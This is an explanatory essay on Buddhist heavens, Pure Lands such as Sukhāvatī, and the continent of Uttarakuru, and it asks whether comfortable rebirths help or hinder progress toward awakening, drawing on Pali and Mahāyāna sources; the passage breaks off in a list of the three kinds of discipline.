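# Buddhist Heavens and Pure Lands: Realms of Pleasure and Realms Designed for Practice

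## Rebirth, heavens and the conditions for awakening

Buddhist heavens are regions of the universe where gods live long and mostly pleasant lives, die, and are reborn somewhere else. Pure Lands are worlds that Buddhas have prepared so that people born there after death can finish the Buddhist path under better conditions than ours. Buddhist writers describe both in similar terms, with radiant bodies, jewelled surroundings and very long lives. But a god's stay in heaven is the result of past good deeds, whereas people hope for a Pure Land because a living Buddha teaches there. The best known is Sukhāvatī, the "Land of Bliss" of the Buddha Amitābha, far to the west of this world, where many Buddhists in China, Japan, Korea and Vietnam hope to go when they die. Buddhists have long asked whether the comfort of either kind of paradise helps or hinders a person who wants to reach awakening, and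 the answers depend on Indian ideas about rebirth.

### Rebirth and the way out of it

Saṃsāra is the round of birth, death and rebirth. *The Buddhist Cosmos* (Punnadhammo, 2018), a survey of the early Buddhist universe by a monk of the Theravāda (the school dominant in Sri Lanka and South-East Asia), describes it as a wandering with no beginning and no purpose. Karma, which is intentional action of body, speech or mind, keeps it going. Skilful acts later bring pleasant results and unskilful acts bring painful ones, with no god passing judgement. When a person dies, the next moment of consciousness arises in a new body, and karma determines which. No soul passes between the bodies, since Buddhists think of consciousness as a process.

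According to Jootla's *Teacher of the Devas*, an essay on the Buddha's dealings with the gods, the deed that takes effect at death may come from the life just ending or from any earlier one. A god who has lived blamelessly can therefore still fall into a bad rebirth because of a deed from a much earlier life.

Nirvana is the end of craving and of rebirth. Punnadhammo, following the early scholastic analysis of the Buddha's teaching, places it outside the cosmos, so no heaven counts as nirvana. The Theravāda describes four stages on the way to it. A stream-enterer has had a first glimpse of nirvana, will be reborn at most seven more times, and can never be reborn below the human level. A once-returner will come back to the human world at most once. A non-returner never comes back and is reborn, if at all, only in the Pure Abodes, a group of high heavens that are not Pure Lands despite the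 name. An arhat, at the last stage, has reached nirvana by following a Buddha's teaching.

Mahāyāna Buddhists, whose scriptures began to circulate around the start of the Common Era, consider arhatship too narrow a goal. They follow the path of the bodhisattva, who vows to become a Buddha for the sake of all beings and accepts an immense number of further births to do so. (Theravāda Buddhists agree that bodhisattvas exist but consider them very rare.) A practitioner can lose progress over so many lives, so Mahāyāna writers care a great deal about non-retrogression, the stage from which a practitioner can no longer fall back and is certain to become a Buddha. It gives the bodhisattva roughly the same assurance that stream-entry gives the future arhat. Anyone who has reached neither stage, including a god, can still fall back.

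### The order of the heavens

The early discourses list five destinations for rebirth: the hells, the ghosts, the animals, humans and gods. Later schools added a sixth for the asuras, ferocious beings endlessly at war with the gods. A Buddhist god (deva) is mortal, did not create the world and does not save anyone in it. Gods have no parents and appear fully formed where their karma has brought them, as do the beings in the hells.

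Buddhists also sort the same population into Three Realms. In the lowest, the desire realm, the five senses dominate the mind, and beings spend their time chasing pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. It contains the hells, ghosts, animals, asuras and humans, and above the humans it has six heavens. Two of these are on Mount Sumeru, the colossal mountain at the centre of each world, which by Punnadhammo's reckoning is taller than the distance from the Earth to the Moon. The other four are in the air above it. Sotomura (2015), in *The Buddhist Heavens 天*, a manual compiled mainly from Chinese translations of Indian scriptures, gives the order and the meanings of the names:

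| From the bottom | Heaven | Meaning of the name | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caturmahārājakāyika | The Four Great Kings and their retinues | On Mount Sumeru |
| 2 | Trayastriṃśa | The Thirty-Three | Summit of Mount Sumeru |
| 3 | Yāma | Wonderful times | Above the mountain |
| 4 | Tuṣita | Wonderful joys | Above the mountain |
| 5 | Nirmāṇarati | Pleasure in creation | Above the mountain |
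| 6 | Paranirmitavaśavartin | Pleasure in others' creation | Above the mountain |

Jootla explains that generosity and good morals are enough for rebirth in any of the six heavens, and that meditation is not required. People may therefore be reborn there without ever having taken an interest in the Buddhist path. She adds that few of the gods in these heavens understand the Dharma, the Buddha's teaching, at all.

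Rebirth in the other two realms comes through meditation. According to a guide to the scripture *The Limits of Life* by 84000, a project that translates the Tibetan Buddhist canon, wholesome deeds lead to fortunate births, and mastering successive stages of meditative absorption leads to higher ones. The form realm has four tiers, one for each of four absorptions (dhyāna), and a person who holds an absorption at the moment of death is reborn on the matching tier. The gods there, called brahmās, have subtle bodies of light, no gender and no need of ordinary food.

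Ancient schools disagreed about how many heavens the form realm contains, and Sotomura's tables show counts of sixteen, seventeen and eighteen. The counts differ mostly because the schools disagreed about which gods have their own heaven. One branch of the Sarvāstivāda, an influential Indian school, counted no separate heaven for the god Great Brahmā or for a class of gods without perception. Another branch counted one for Great Brahmā only, and the Dharmaguptaka school counted one for each.

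The formless realm has four classes of gods who consist of mind alone. In the fifth-century *Abhidharmakośa*, translated by Pruden, Vasubandhu denies that this realm is a place. Punnadhammo explains that only bodies have a location, and these gods have no bodies. Theravāda summaries list thirty-one planes across the Three Realms, with eleven in the desire realm, sixteen in the form realm and four in the formless realm.

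Because the upper realms correspond to meditative absorptions, they are levels of consciousness as well as regions. During deep meditation, a human being has much the same mind as a brahmā. Some modern teachers read the whole scheme as psychology, with hells and heavens as states people pass through in one human life. The classical authors clearly meant places too, with distances and populations. The two readings are compatible, and under either it is reasonable to ask how ease affects a practitioner.

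### The eight inopportune births

The Buddha gives the conditions for practice in a short discourse in the *Aṅguttara Nikāya* (8.29), one of the collections of his sermons in Pali, the scriptural language of the Theravāda. Bodhi (2012), in *Inopportune Moments*, translates it. People like to say that the world has "gained the opportunity", the Buddha remarks, without knowing what an opportunity is. He then lists eight situations in which nobody can live the spiritual life. In the first seven a Buddha has appeared and is teaching, and the person has taken birth:

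1. In a hell. The Buddha gives no reason, but Jootla's account of the lower births fits: the suffering is gross and unrelenting, and chances to do good are rare. What is missing is any relief from pain.
2. Among the animals. The same holds, and presumably an animal also lacks a mind that could follow a sermon.
3. Among the "afflicted spirits", the ghosts, who again have no respite.
4. In "a certain order of long-lived devas". These gods have comfort in abundance and lack, on the usual explanation, the means to hear.
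5. In the outlying provinces, where monks, nuns and lay followers do not travel. The person has no access to the teaching.
6. In the central provinces, the part of India where the Buddha taught, but with wrong view. Such a person holds that deeds have no results, that there is no other world, and that nobody has ever seen the truth of these things directly. Right view is missing.
7. In the central provinces, but too dull to tell what is well stated from what is badly stated. A sound mind is missing.

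The eighth case reverses the others. The person is intelligent and lives in the central provinces, but no Buddha has appeared and nobody teaches the Dharma.

The Buddha concludes that there is only one right occasion for practice, when all these conditions are met at once. Practice therefore requires a Buddha's teaching in the world, some contact with the people who carry it, a mind that can understand it and does not reject it without considering it, and enough freedom from pain to pay attention. Anyone can judge a heaven or a Pure Land by these requirements as easily as a province of ancient India.

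Only the fourth item concerns heavens. The Pali phrase is singular and refers to one order of long-lived gods, which the Buddha does not name. The notes to the translation in dhamma.gift's *Inopportune Moments* report that the old Pali commentator took the phrase to mean the gods without perception, who have a body but no active mind. 84000 explains that meditators are reborn among them through an attainment without consciousness, which even people who have not reached stream-entry can achieve. To Bodhi, the phrase also seems to cover the gods of the formless realm, who have no bodies, cannot hear the Buddha or his disciples, and so cannot become even stream-enterers.

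Jenkins (2026) gives a third reading in *Sanskrit Antecedents for the Expression ‘Pure Land’*, applying the term only to the formless gods because they live longest. He argues that the texts that warn against birth among them recommend the other heavens in the same context. He also notes that talk of heaven was a standard part of the graduated sermon with which the Buddha led newcomers towards stream-entry.

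The three readings differ over which gods are meant, but in all of them the ban leaves out the six heavens of the desire realm and nearly all those of the form realm. This evidence does not show that the Buddha ruled out heavens as such.

Jenkins goes further and calls the heavens "ideal for attaining liberation", but the evidence for this is thinner. The discourse concerns what makes practice impossible, and a place where practice is possible can still be a poor place to practise. Jootla argues that most heavens are like this, because bliss hides impermanence from the gods, and a being who does not notice that everything passes has no motive to let go of it. She considers the human world the best place to practise, and says that many intelligent gods long to be born there. Pleasure is not among the Buddha's eight obstacles, so her objection adds a different kind of requirement, which is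 that a practitioner needs a reason to begin.

The Buddha also did not treat hardship as a help in itself. In another discourse from the same collection (5.54), which Tan (2012) translates in *Samayâsamaya Sutta*, he lists good and bad times for spiritual effort, based on a person's age and health, the food supply, and the state of society and the monastic community. Good health and enough food are among the favourable conditions. The early discourses therefore allow for a comfortable place that is good for practice, provided that somebody teaches there and the inhabitants have reason to listen.

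### Buddha-fields and Pure Lands

A Buddha-field is the world in which a particular Buddha teaches. Mahāyāna Buddhists hold that there are countless Buddhas, each with a field, and that fields may be pure, impure or mixed. Our world, Sahā, is usually classed as the impure field of Śākyamuni, the historical Buddha. A Pure Land is a purified field. Tricycle's *Pure Land Buddhism*, an introduction for beginners, defines it as a realm that a Buddha creates through vows and accumulated merit, where people can practice without the usual distraction and suffering. Of the many Pure Lands, Akṣobhya's land Abhirati, in the east, may be the subject of the oldest scripture about a Pure Land, and Sukhāvatī, in the west, became by far the most popular.

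For some decades scholars writing in English, including Jan Nattier and Luis Gómez, held that "Pure Land" was a Chinese coinage with no Sanskrit term behind it. Jenkins's article is mainly an attack on that view. He finds the Sanskrit for "purified Buddha-field" (*pariśuddhaṃ buddhakṣetram*) seven times in the *Vimalakīrtinirdeśa*, a Mahāyāna scripture, and related phrases in the *Lotus Sutra* and several others. He admits that his Sanskrit copies are much later than the first Chinese translations, so they cannot show what wording those translators worked from. But translations attributed to the second and third centuries already use Chinese phrases for a pure Buddha-land in passages that contrast pure lands with impure ones, and the surviving Sanskrit of these scriptures makes the same contrast in matching words. An Indian origin is therefore very likely. The Indian texts also refer more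 often to *purifying* a field than to a pure one, and purification is work that a bodhisattva undertakes on the way to becoming a Buddha.

Pure Lands differ from heavens mainly in being designed for teaching. Gods are born in a heaven because of their own deeds, and there may be no one among them who knows the Dharma. A Pure Land exists because a bodhisattva vowed to produce it, and a Buddha lives there. In Sukhāvatī, people gain entry largely through Amitābha's vows. This difference in how people get in is not absolute. Jenkins cites the *Milindapañha*, an early dialogue between a king and a monk, for the claim that a man who has done evil for a hundred years will reach heaven if he thinks of the Buddha as he dies.

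A god in an ordinary heaven dies and may be reborn in a lower realm. By contrast, *The Three Pure Land Sutras* (Inagaki and Stewart, 2003) places Sukhāvatī beyond saṃsāra, and Chinese Buddhists have commonly put it outside the Three Realms, so a person who arrives there has left the cycle of rebirth. Yet the categories overlap at one point, since Tricycle also counts a Pure Land of Maitreya, the next Buddha, inside Tuṣita, the fourth heaven of the desire realm.

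The appearance of the Pure Lands draws heavily on the heavens, and Jenkins traces this influence through the vocabulary. Indian Buddhists called heavenly rebirth a "happy" birth, using the word *sukha*, which also appears in Sukhāvatī. Amitābha's two names, Amitāyus ("limitless life") and Amitābha ("limitless light"), come from long life and radiance, which every god has. Authors often compare the delights of a Pure Land with those of the gods and declare the Pure Land's better.

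### The three Sukhāvatī scriptures

The Japanese scholar Kōtatsu Fujita, quoted by Inagaki and Stewart, counted about 290 scriptures in the Chinese Buddhist canon that mention Amitābha and his land, more than 13 per cent of the total. Hōnen (1133–1212), who founded the first independent Pure Land school in Japan, singled out three of them.

In the *Larger Sukhāvatīvyūha*, a king becomes a monk named Dharmākara, makes forty-eight vows about his future land, and fulfills them to become Amitābha. Inagaki and Stewart date the first Chinese translation to the middle of the second century, and a table in *Buddhist Literature from Gandhāra written in Kharoṣṭhī script* dates it to 170–190 CE, so the Indian original must be at least that old. Japanese followers traditionally date the version they use to 252, according to an account reproduced by Sacred Texts. Five Chinese translations survive, the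 last from 980. The early Chinese versions are older than the Sanskrit fragments that Jenkins cites, which are from the sixth or seventh century.

The *Smaller Sukhāvatīvyūha* briefly describes the land and its inhabitants. Kumārajīva, a famous Central Asian translator, put it into Chinese in about 402. The third text, the *Contemplation Sutra*, opens with Queen Vaidehī, imprisoned by her son, asking the Buddha for a land without sorrow. He shows her many Buddha-fields, and when she chooses Amitābha's, he teaches her thirteen stages of visualisation for seeing it. The Chinese text is usually dated to the first half of the fifth century. No Sanskrit version has been found, and many scholars suspect that the sutra was composed in Central Asia or China.

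## The Heaven of the Thirty-Three: long pleasure that ends in a fall

The Heaven of the Thirty-Three, on the summit of Mount Sumeru, is the setting of many Buddhist stories about gods. Its king is Sakka (Śakra in Sanskrit), the Buddhist form of Indra, a warrior god and slayer of demons in older Indian religion. Buddhist storytellers made him a gentle lay disciple, as Anālayo explains in *Saṁyukta-āgama Studies* (2015). In one tale he is fleeing from the asuras when he sees that his retreat will destroy some birds' nests, so he turns back to face them and wins.

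The gods here live very well. *Nandana Sutta* (Tan, 2018) describes their main park, Nandana, where Sakka's nymphs (apsarases) sing and dance. These gods have senses like ours without the bodily discomforts. They also have a hall for listening to the Dharma, which *Sakka's Questions* (Ancient Buddhist Texts) describes as 300 leagues wide. Although the inhabitants are mostly decent and comfortable and hear the teaching at least now and then, they do badly as practitioners.

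### Thirty-six million years

In *The Sūtra on the Limits of Life* (trans. Galasek 2021), the Buddha calculates how long these gods live. A hundred human years pass during one day and night in their heaven. Their months have thirty days, their years have twelve months, and they live for a thousand of these years.

- One divine year is 12 × 30 = 360 divine days.
- One divine life is 1,000 × 360 = 360,000 divine days.
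- At 100 human years to the day, that makes 360,000 × 100 = 36,000,000 human years.

The Vibhaṅga, a scholastic book of the Theravāda, has the same total by the same steps. It is a maximum, since the Buddha adds that gods may die early. In the other heavens of the desire realm he doubles both the length of the day and the number of years at each step up, so the lifespan grows fourfold each time:

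| Heaven | One day, in human years | Lifespan, in the gods' own years | Lifespan, in human years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caturmahārājakāyika | 50 | 500 | 9 million |
| Trayastriṃśa (the Thirty-Three) | 100 | 1,000 | 36 million |
| Yāma | 200 | 2,000 | 144 million |
| Tuṣita | 400 | 4,000 | 576 million |
| Nirmāṇarati | 800 | 8,000 | 2,304 million |
| Paranirmitavaśavartin | 1,600 | 16,000 | 9,216 million |

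He then uses each heavenly lifespan as the length of one day in a hell. A day in the hell called Black Thread lasts 36 million human years, the lifespan of a god of the Thirty-Three, and beings stay there for up to a thousand years of such days, or 12.96 trillion human years. A god who fell from the Thirty-Three into Black Thread could spend 360,000 times as long there as in heaven.

On this scale, human events pass too quickly for the gods to notice. By tradition, Śākyamuni taught for about forty-five years, which is less than eleven hours in the heaven, so a god who spent the day in the park could miss all of his teaching. The roughly 2,500 years since then amount to twenty-five days there.

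Length cannot be the whole explanation, because a god lives a thousand of his own years, only ten times the century that the Buddha gives a human being of his day. But a human gets warnings along the way. In the same sermon, the Buddha divides a hundred-year life into ten stages, from the infant lying on its back to the old person with nothing left but death, and anyone who lives that long goes through all of them. A god has no childhood, does not age or fall ill, and sees the first sign of decay only shortly before he dies.

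(Nobody should press the ratio too hard. An hour in the heaven ought to cost a visitor about four years on earth, yet in the stories monks go up, hold a conversation, and come back to find everything as they left it.)

### How a pleasant life blocks practice

A short discourse named after the park is about a god who has only just arrived (Saṃyutta Nikāya 1.11). In the company of his nymphs, he declares that nothing compares with Nandana. An older goddess rebukes him with a saying of the arhats, that all conditioned things are impermanent. The Pali commentator adds that the newcomer thought his good fortune was permanent.

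Other gods have made the same mistake for much longer. They can believe themselves permanent for millions of years, until a Buddha appears and corrects them with a single sermon. In dhamma.gift's *The Lion* (Saṃyutta Nikāya 22.78), the Buddha describes a lion that comes out at dusk and roars. Birds fly up, burrowing animals run for their holes, and the king's elephants break their thongs and flee in terror. Long-lived gods in high palaces react in much the same way when a Buddha teaches how body, feeling, perception, volition and consciousness arise and pass away. They discover that they are impermanent, "though we thought ourselves permanent". The Buddha is speaking of long-lived, happy gods in general and does not mention the Thirty-Three by name. The commentator exempts gods who are already advanced disciples. He thinks the others feel both ordinary fright and the fear that belongs to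 strong insight, when a meditator sees clearly that things do not last, so their terror is partly a sign of progress.

A sermon is not enough for Sakka. In *The Shorter Craving-Destruction Discourse* (Majjhima Nikāya 37) he asks the Buddha how a monk becomes free by ending craving. The Buddha answers that nothing is worth holding on to, and that a monk who knows this sees every feeling, pleasant or painful, as impermanent and lets it go. Sakka bows and leaves, apparently delighted. Moggallāna, one of the Buddha's leading disciples, is sitting nearby and wonders whether Sakka has understood any of it, so he follows him to the heaven and finds him in a park with five hundred musicians.

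Moggallāna asks Sakka what the Buddha said. Sakka replies that he is busy with his own duties and those of the other gods, and that even things he has learned well suddenly vanish from his mind. He then offers a tour of the palace he built after beating the asuras. By Anālayo's reading, it has 700 chambers with seven maidens in each and seven attendants for each maiden. In a Chinese version that Anālayo translates, Sakka admits that the gods of the Thirty-Three are attached to pleasure and only sometimes remember things, and he suggests that Moggallāna ask the Buddha himself. Anālayo takes the episode as comedy, which seems right.

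Moggallāna walks round the palace and politely remarks that Sakka, the king of the gods, must have earned it by past good deeds. But he decides that Sakka is living far too carelessly, and he shakes the whole building with his toe. Sakka's hair stands on end. When Moggallāna repeats his question, this time Sakka recites the Buddha's answer in full.

Evidently Sakka still knew the teaching but could not recall it while he was enjoying himself, and a fright brought it back. (The Chinese version just mentioned lacks the recitation, but the Pali and another Chinese version both have it.) In the Pali, Moggallāna wants to arouse *saṃvega*, a shock that makes a person feel the need to act. The teaching itself was sufficient, because according to the commentator Moggallāna became an arhat after hearing the same words. Sakka is already a stream-enterer, certain to reach nirvana eventually, yet the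 heaven can make even him idle.

The pleasures of this heaven do not distract everyone from practice. Tan retells a discourse about a monk who works himself to death without reaching his goal and wakes in this heaven, leaning against a doorpost. Nymphs gather round him with songs and music, but his habits are strong enough to survive rebirth, at least for a while, and he keeps behaving like a monk until they show him his new body in a mirror. Dismayed, he goes to the Buddha for further instruction.

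The Saṃyutta commentator writes that nobody in hell or heaven can live the religious life that leads to awakening, because the pain of hell is extreme and the constant enjoyment of heaven breeds negligence. He considers the human world the right place for it because it has both pleasure and pain. In Aṅguttara Nikāya 9.21, the Buddha also credits humans with more courage and mindfulness than the gods of the Thirty-Three. Sakka fits the commentator's description of negligence very well, but the claim that nobody in heaven can live this life is too strong, since the same commentator describes gods who tremble at the Buddha's teaching and gain insight from it.

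### Spending without earning

Pleasure also costs something, since a god is using up his past good deeds. Tan compares him to someone on a long holiday at a resort, paying with borrowed money and earning nothing. In *Itivuttaka 83*, a short discourse from another Pali collection, the Buddha describes how the holiday ends. Five omens appear when a god is about to die:

1. His garlands wither.
2. His clothes become dirty.
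3. Sweat comes from his armpits.
4. His body loses its brightness.
5. He no longer enjoys his seat in heaven.

The other gods see this and hope that he will go to a good destination, gain something good there, and become well established in it. A monk asks what they mean, and the Buddha replies that the good destination is the human world, the gain is faith in his teaching, and being well established means holding that faith so firmly that nobody can destroy it.

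This fits Jootla's remark that intelligent gods long for a human birth. But in the verses at the end of the discourse, the gods also urge their friend to be generous, do good, and come back to them again and again. They value faith in the Buddha's teaching and tell him to establish others in it, but they seem to think of human life as the place where one earns the next stay in heaven.

Sources disagree about how often gods reach a good rebirth when they die. In one passage that Tan discusses, a goddess praises the happiness of the heaven's maidens to the monk Anuruddha, and he replies that they are miserable. The commentator explains that this is because they will surely fall into hell. Tan (2016), in *(Tika) Deva Sutta*, describes how an unprepared god could see death coming, panic, and die afraid, which allows some old bad deed to take effect. But a fall into hell cannot be certain for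 all of them, since the gods in the Itivuttaka expect that a human birth is at least possible. In Ancient Buddhist Texts' account of the omens of death, gods with little merit worry about where they are going, while those with plenty of it remember their good deeds and stay calm. When Sakka sees the omens, he is afraid of losing his palace, his assembly hall and his coral tree a hundred leagues high.

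The Buddha discouraged monks from aiming at heaven. In the discourse that Tan translates (Aṅguttara Nikāya 3.18), he asks them whether they would be pained, ashamed and disgusted if members of other sects supposed that they lived as monks in order to be reborn among the gods. They agree that they would. He tells them they should feel the same about heavenly long life, beauty, happiness, glory and power, and even more so about their own misconduct in body, speech and mind.

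In the last clause, the Buddha ranks heaven as less shameful than wrongdoing. He is also speaking to monks, who have given up their homes and families for something else, so a monk who wants heaven has misunderstood the purpose of becoming a monk. With newcomers, he spoke of heaven freely, as the graduated sermon shows.

### Nanda and the five hundred nymphs

One monk who wanted this heaven was Nanda, the Buddha's half-brother, and the Buddha encouraged him. *(Arahatta) Nanda Sutta* (Tan, 2009) recounts from the Pali commentaries how Nanda became a monk. The Buddha called on him during his wedding festivities, handed him his alms bowl and walked off. Nanda followed him to the monastery, and when the Buddha asked whether he would like to be ordained, he felt unable to refuse.

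The *Nanda Sutta* (Udāna 3.2) begins with Nanda telling the other monks that he is going to give up monastic life. He cannot stop thinking of the young woman who looked at him as he left home, her hair half combed, and told him to hurry back. The Buddha takes him by the arm, and they vanish and reappear in the Heaven of the Thirty-Three, where five hundred nymphs are attending on Sakka. The Buddha asks which is lovelier, the nymphs or the woman at home. Nanda says that compared with the nymphs, she is like a burnt monkey with its ears and nose cut off. The Buddha then guarantees him all five hundred if he carries on as a monk, and Nanda eagerly agrees.

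When the other monks find out, they call him a hired hand. Ashamed, he goes to live alone, practises hard, and before long becomes an arhat. He then goes to release the Buddha from the promise, and the Buddha replies that it lapsed the moment Nanda's mind stopped clinging.

Tan disagrees with one scholar's view that the Buddha deceives Nanda for his own good, arguing that a monk who lived virtuously would have reached heaven in due course, so the Buddha offered only what he could deliver. Tan compares him to a teacher who promises a greedy pupil an exotic dish once he has finished his dinner, by which time the pupil is full. This clears the Buddha of lying, but the arrangement is still not entirely open, because the plan depends on Nanda not knowing that the practice will end his desire for the reward. The ancient commentator Dhammapāla was untroubled, and compared the Buddha to a doctor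 who gives a patient oil to loosen the harmful humours before purging them.

Aśvaghoṣa, a Sanskrit poet of about the second century CE, retold the story at length in his *Saundarananda* ("Handsome Nanda"). In the tenth canto, *A Vision of Heaven*, the Buddha and Nanda stop in the Himalayas on the way up. The Buddha points out a one-eyed monkey and asks whether she or Nanda's wife is more beautiful, and Nanda smirks. In Indra's garden, the trees bear robes, jewellery and musical instruments as fruit, and the women never grow old. After seeing these women, Nanda says that his wife falls as far short of them as the monkey falls short of her.

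Aśvaghoṣa compares the Buddha to a washerman who puts soda ash on dirty clothes, making them dirtier in order to clean them. The Buddha likewise stirs up a greater desire in Nanda to drive out a smaller one. He tells Nanda that nobody can win the heavenly women by force, service, gifts or good looks, and that only religious practice can win them. Nanda takes up a life of strict restraint. He stops missing his wife at once, but now he longs for the heavenly women instead.

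### Ānanda's argument against heaven

In the Udāna, Nanda gives up his desire for the nymphs because the other monks mock him, while in Aśvaghoṣa's eleventh canto, *Negation of Heaven*, his fellow monk Ānanda argues him out of it. Ānanda asks whether the rumours are true, sees the answer in Nanda's face, and says that he feels both amusement and pity.

He starts with Nanda's motive. To practise celibacy in order to enjoy nymphs is like carrying a heavy rock about on one's shoulder so as to have something to sit on. Then he turns to heaven itself, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

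1. Nanda has already won such nymphs and lost them hundreds of times in earlier lives, and he still wants them.
2. Desire is not satisfied by getting what it wants, any more than fire is by dry wood or the sea by water. Without satisfaction there is no peace, and without peace no real enjoyment. The enjoyment that comes from turning the mind inward needs no music, women or ornaments.
3. Heaven runs on merit, and merit runs out. King Śibi gave his own flesh to save a bird, and fell. Nahuṣa ruled the gods and became a snake. Indras have fallen in their hundreds.
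4. When a god's merit is gone he returns to the human world, or else he becomes an animal or a ghost or goes to hell.
5. Dying is worse for gods because they are used to pleasure, and the pain of the fall is greater than all the pleasure that came before it.

Ānanda concludes that heaven is like release on bail, since the prisoner enjoys the comforts of home and then has to go back to prison. He says Nanda should give up his desire for heaven and practise for a state beyond birth and death.

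The third and fourth points show that heaven ends, which anyone who accepts the Buddhist account of karma has to grant, but not that it is bad. Ānanda asks what good a god's pleasures have done him once he has fallen. One could ask the same about any past pleasure, and few people think a good meal was worthless because it ended.

Only the fifth point would make heaven a bad choice judged by pleasure and pain alone, but Ānanda gives no argument for it, and the figures make it implausible. If a god suffers for a whole divine year before he dies, a thousandth of his life, his pain would have to be about a thousand times as intense as his average pleasure to cancel it out. The total changes if he then spends trillions of years in the Black Thread hell. But an old bad deed causes that rebirth, and a human being who had done the same deed would run the same risk. Heaven contributes to the fall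 if Tan is right that gods die badly because they are unprepared, since dying in panic lets the old deed take effect.

Unlike the first point, the second does not depend on heaven ending. If the objects of desire cannot satisfy it, an everlasting garden of nymphs would be no better than a temporary one. Nanda is good evidence for this, because the sight of the nymphs torments him more than it pleases him, and he tells the Buddha that he is on fire and begs for help. The gods fit the argument less well. In the tenth canto Aśvaghoṣa describes them as constantly joyful and free from sorrow, which does not sound like unsatisfied desire.

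Ānanda offers a kind of reply when he compares meditators who have reached heaven to fish that have swum into a net in a pond and go on moving about contentedly because they do not know what has happened. On this view the gods' contentment is real, but heaven is dangerous because they wrongly believe they are safe. The Buddha makes the same complaint in the lion discourse.

The Buddha is harsher at the end of the sermon on lifespans, where he refuses to praise any existence, however brief, from the lowest hell to the highest heaven. He says all of it is suffering and compares it to filth, which stinks even in small amounts. This condemns heaven in itself, but it condemns human life equally, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

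Ānanda's argument is strongest for someone in Nanda's position. Nanda is human, has a Buddha for a teacher, and can reach nirvana, so working toward thirty-six million years with the nymphs would be a poor use of his effort. A lay person without these prospects who gives to the poor in the hope of heaven loses much less.

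## Uttarakuru: a continent without work or religious life

Buddhist authors also describe a very comfortable place where humans live, the continent of Uttarakuru. It is the northern one of four continents in the ocean around Mount Sumeru, and we live on the southern one, Jambudvīpa. The people of Uttarakuru are born to mothers, eat rice and die after a thousand years, which is ten days in the Heaven of the Thirty-Three. But they never work, own nothing, do not fall ill and treat one another well. None of them makes any progress towards awakening, and the reason is less obvious than it was with Sakka, because they are neither greedy nor inconsiderate.

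The legend is older than Buddhism. Punnadhammo quotes a scholar of the Hindu epics on a northern people, the Uttara Kurus, who wear clothes that grow on trees, feel no jealousy and live for eleven thousand years. Buddhists kept most of the legend, shortened the people's lifespan, and added a judgement about how useful such a life is to someone who wants to be free of rebirth.

### Rice that nobody plants

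The best-known Pali account is a poem in Dīgha Nikāya 32. In it, Vessavaṇa, the god who rules the northern quarter, teaches the Buddha verses that protect people from yakkhas, a class of dangerous spirits. In *The Āṭānāṭiya Discourse*, a translation of the poem, he describes the people of Uttarakuru as "unselfish, without possessions". They do not sow or plough. Their rice ripens without husk or chaff, and they cook it on hot stones. The Pali commentator adds that nobody there thinks of food, clothing or a wife as his own.

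Vessavaṇa then mentions, without explanation, that people ride about the country on women, men, girls and boys. The commentator says the riders are Vessavaṇa's own yakkhas, who cannot seize anyone with right view and mostly take people from the borderlands. He tells of one such man, who slept a great deal and explained to a monk that Vessavaṇa's slaves were tired every night. A note in another translation, *Āṭānāṭiya Sutta*, treats the passage only as a curiosity. Punnadhammo suspects that two old traditions were merged here. He is probably right, since the Pali subcommentary he translates denies that Uttarakuru has any slaves.

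The Buddha gives a longer description in the Dīrgha Āgama, a collection of discourses that survives in Chinese. In Dharma Pearls' *The Long Discourses*, he tells the monks about iron kettles with a gem in the bottom, which cooks the rice and goes out when the food is ready. Trees up to thirty-five kilometres tall bear perfume, clothes, ornaments, dishes, fruit and musical instruments, and they bend down so that people can reach. Bathers leave their clothes on the river bank and afterwards put on whatever they find. People wander from park to park, playing music for up to a week at a time, and have no fixed homes. (There is still a trace of property at mealtimes, because a meal has an "owner", and the food runs out only when he gets up.)

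Families hardly exist. A man who wants a woman looks at her and walks away, and she follows him into the woods. If they are close relatives, the trees stay upright and the two part. Otherwise, the trees bend over to screen them. Pregnancy lasts about a week. The mother leaves the baby at a crossroads, where passers-by feed it milk from their fingers. Within another week the child grows up and joins the adults. Nobody mourns the dead. People dress the corpse and leave it at a crossroads, and a bird carries it to another region.

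In Pruden's translation of the *Abhidharmakośa*, Vasubandhu says that people on our own continent once lived almost as easily as the people of Uttarakuru. The first inhabitants resembled the gods of the form realm. Then they grew attached to the taste of food, became lazy, began storing food, divided up the land, and had to pay someone to guard the fields. Bad conduct spread, and human life will eventually shrink to ten years. The people of Uttarakuru never started hoarding, and they always live their full thousand years.

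### Three populations compared

In Aṅguttara Nikāya 9.21, the Buddha compares the people of Uttarakuru with the gods of the Thirty-Three and the people of Jambudvīpa. Each group surpasses both of the others in three respects. Dhamma.gift's *Respects* carries Bodhi's translation, which gives them as follows:

| Population | Surpasses the other two in |
|---|---|
| People of Uttarakuru | Freedom from selfishness and possessiveness; a fixed lifespan; exceptional living conditions |
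| Gods of the Thirty-Three | Celestial lifespan; celestial beauty; celestial happiness |
| People of Jambudvīpa | Heroism; mindfulness; the living of the spiritual life |

The translation "exceptional living conditions" is doubtful, because the manuscripts differ over the Pali word and Bodhi admits that he is guessing. In an older translation, *Ṭhāna Suttaṁ*, Hare takes the word as a heading ("special qualities") and reaches three qualities by counting unselfishness and lack of greed separately. The fixed lifespan is an advantage even over the gods, who live up to 36,000 times as long but can die early, for instance in battle with the asuras.

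The Buddha does not explain why our continent comes first in the last three. For courage, the likeliest reason is that Uttarakuru never calls for any. It has no snakes, no disease and no disputes over property, and nobody there has to fear what comes after death. (One edition of the Pali, Hare notes, prints *surā*, "strong drink", instead of *sūrā*, which would make drinking our speciality.)

The ancient commentator does explain mindfulness, giving the familiar reason that people need a mixture of pleasure and pain, which neither heaven nor hell offers. Punnadhammo takes this to mean that only the people of Jambudvīpa have a suitable mixture. This seems fair, since the subcommentator describes hardly any pain in Uttarakuru. Mothers give birth without suffering, the women always look sixteen and the men twenty-five, and the dying feel neither sorrow nor joy.

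For the religious life, the commentator gives a different reason. Buddhas appear only in Jambudvīpa, as do the solitary Buddhas who awaken without a teacher, and only here can anyone follow the Buddhist path in full.

### Good conduct without vows

Vasubandhu treats the people of Uttarakuru, whom he calls the Kurus, as a special case in his chapter on karma. Part of the chapter concerns discipline (*saṃvara*), a lasting restraint that a person acquires and continues to possess even when doing nothing in particular. It comes in three forms, as Pruden translates them:

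- **Vowed discipline**, from undertaking the rules of a lay follower, a novice, a monk or a nun.
- **Discipline from absorption**, from reaching a dhyāna in meditation.
- **Pure discipline**, which belongs to the noble ones, people who have already entered the path to nirvana.

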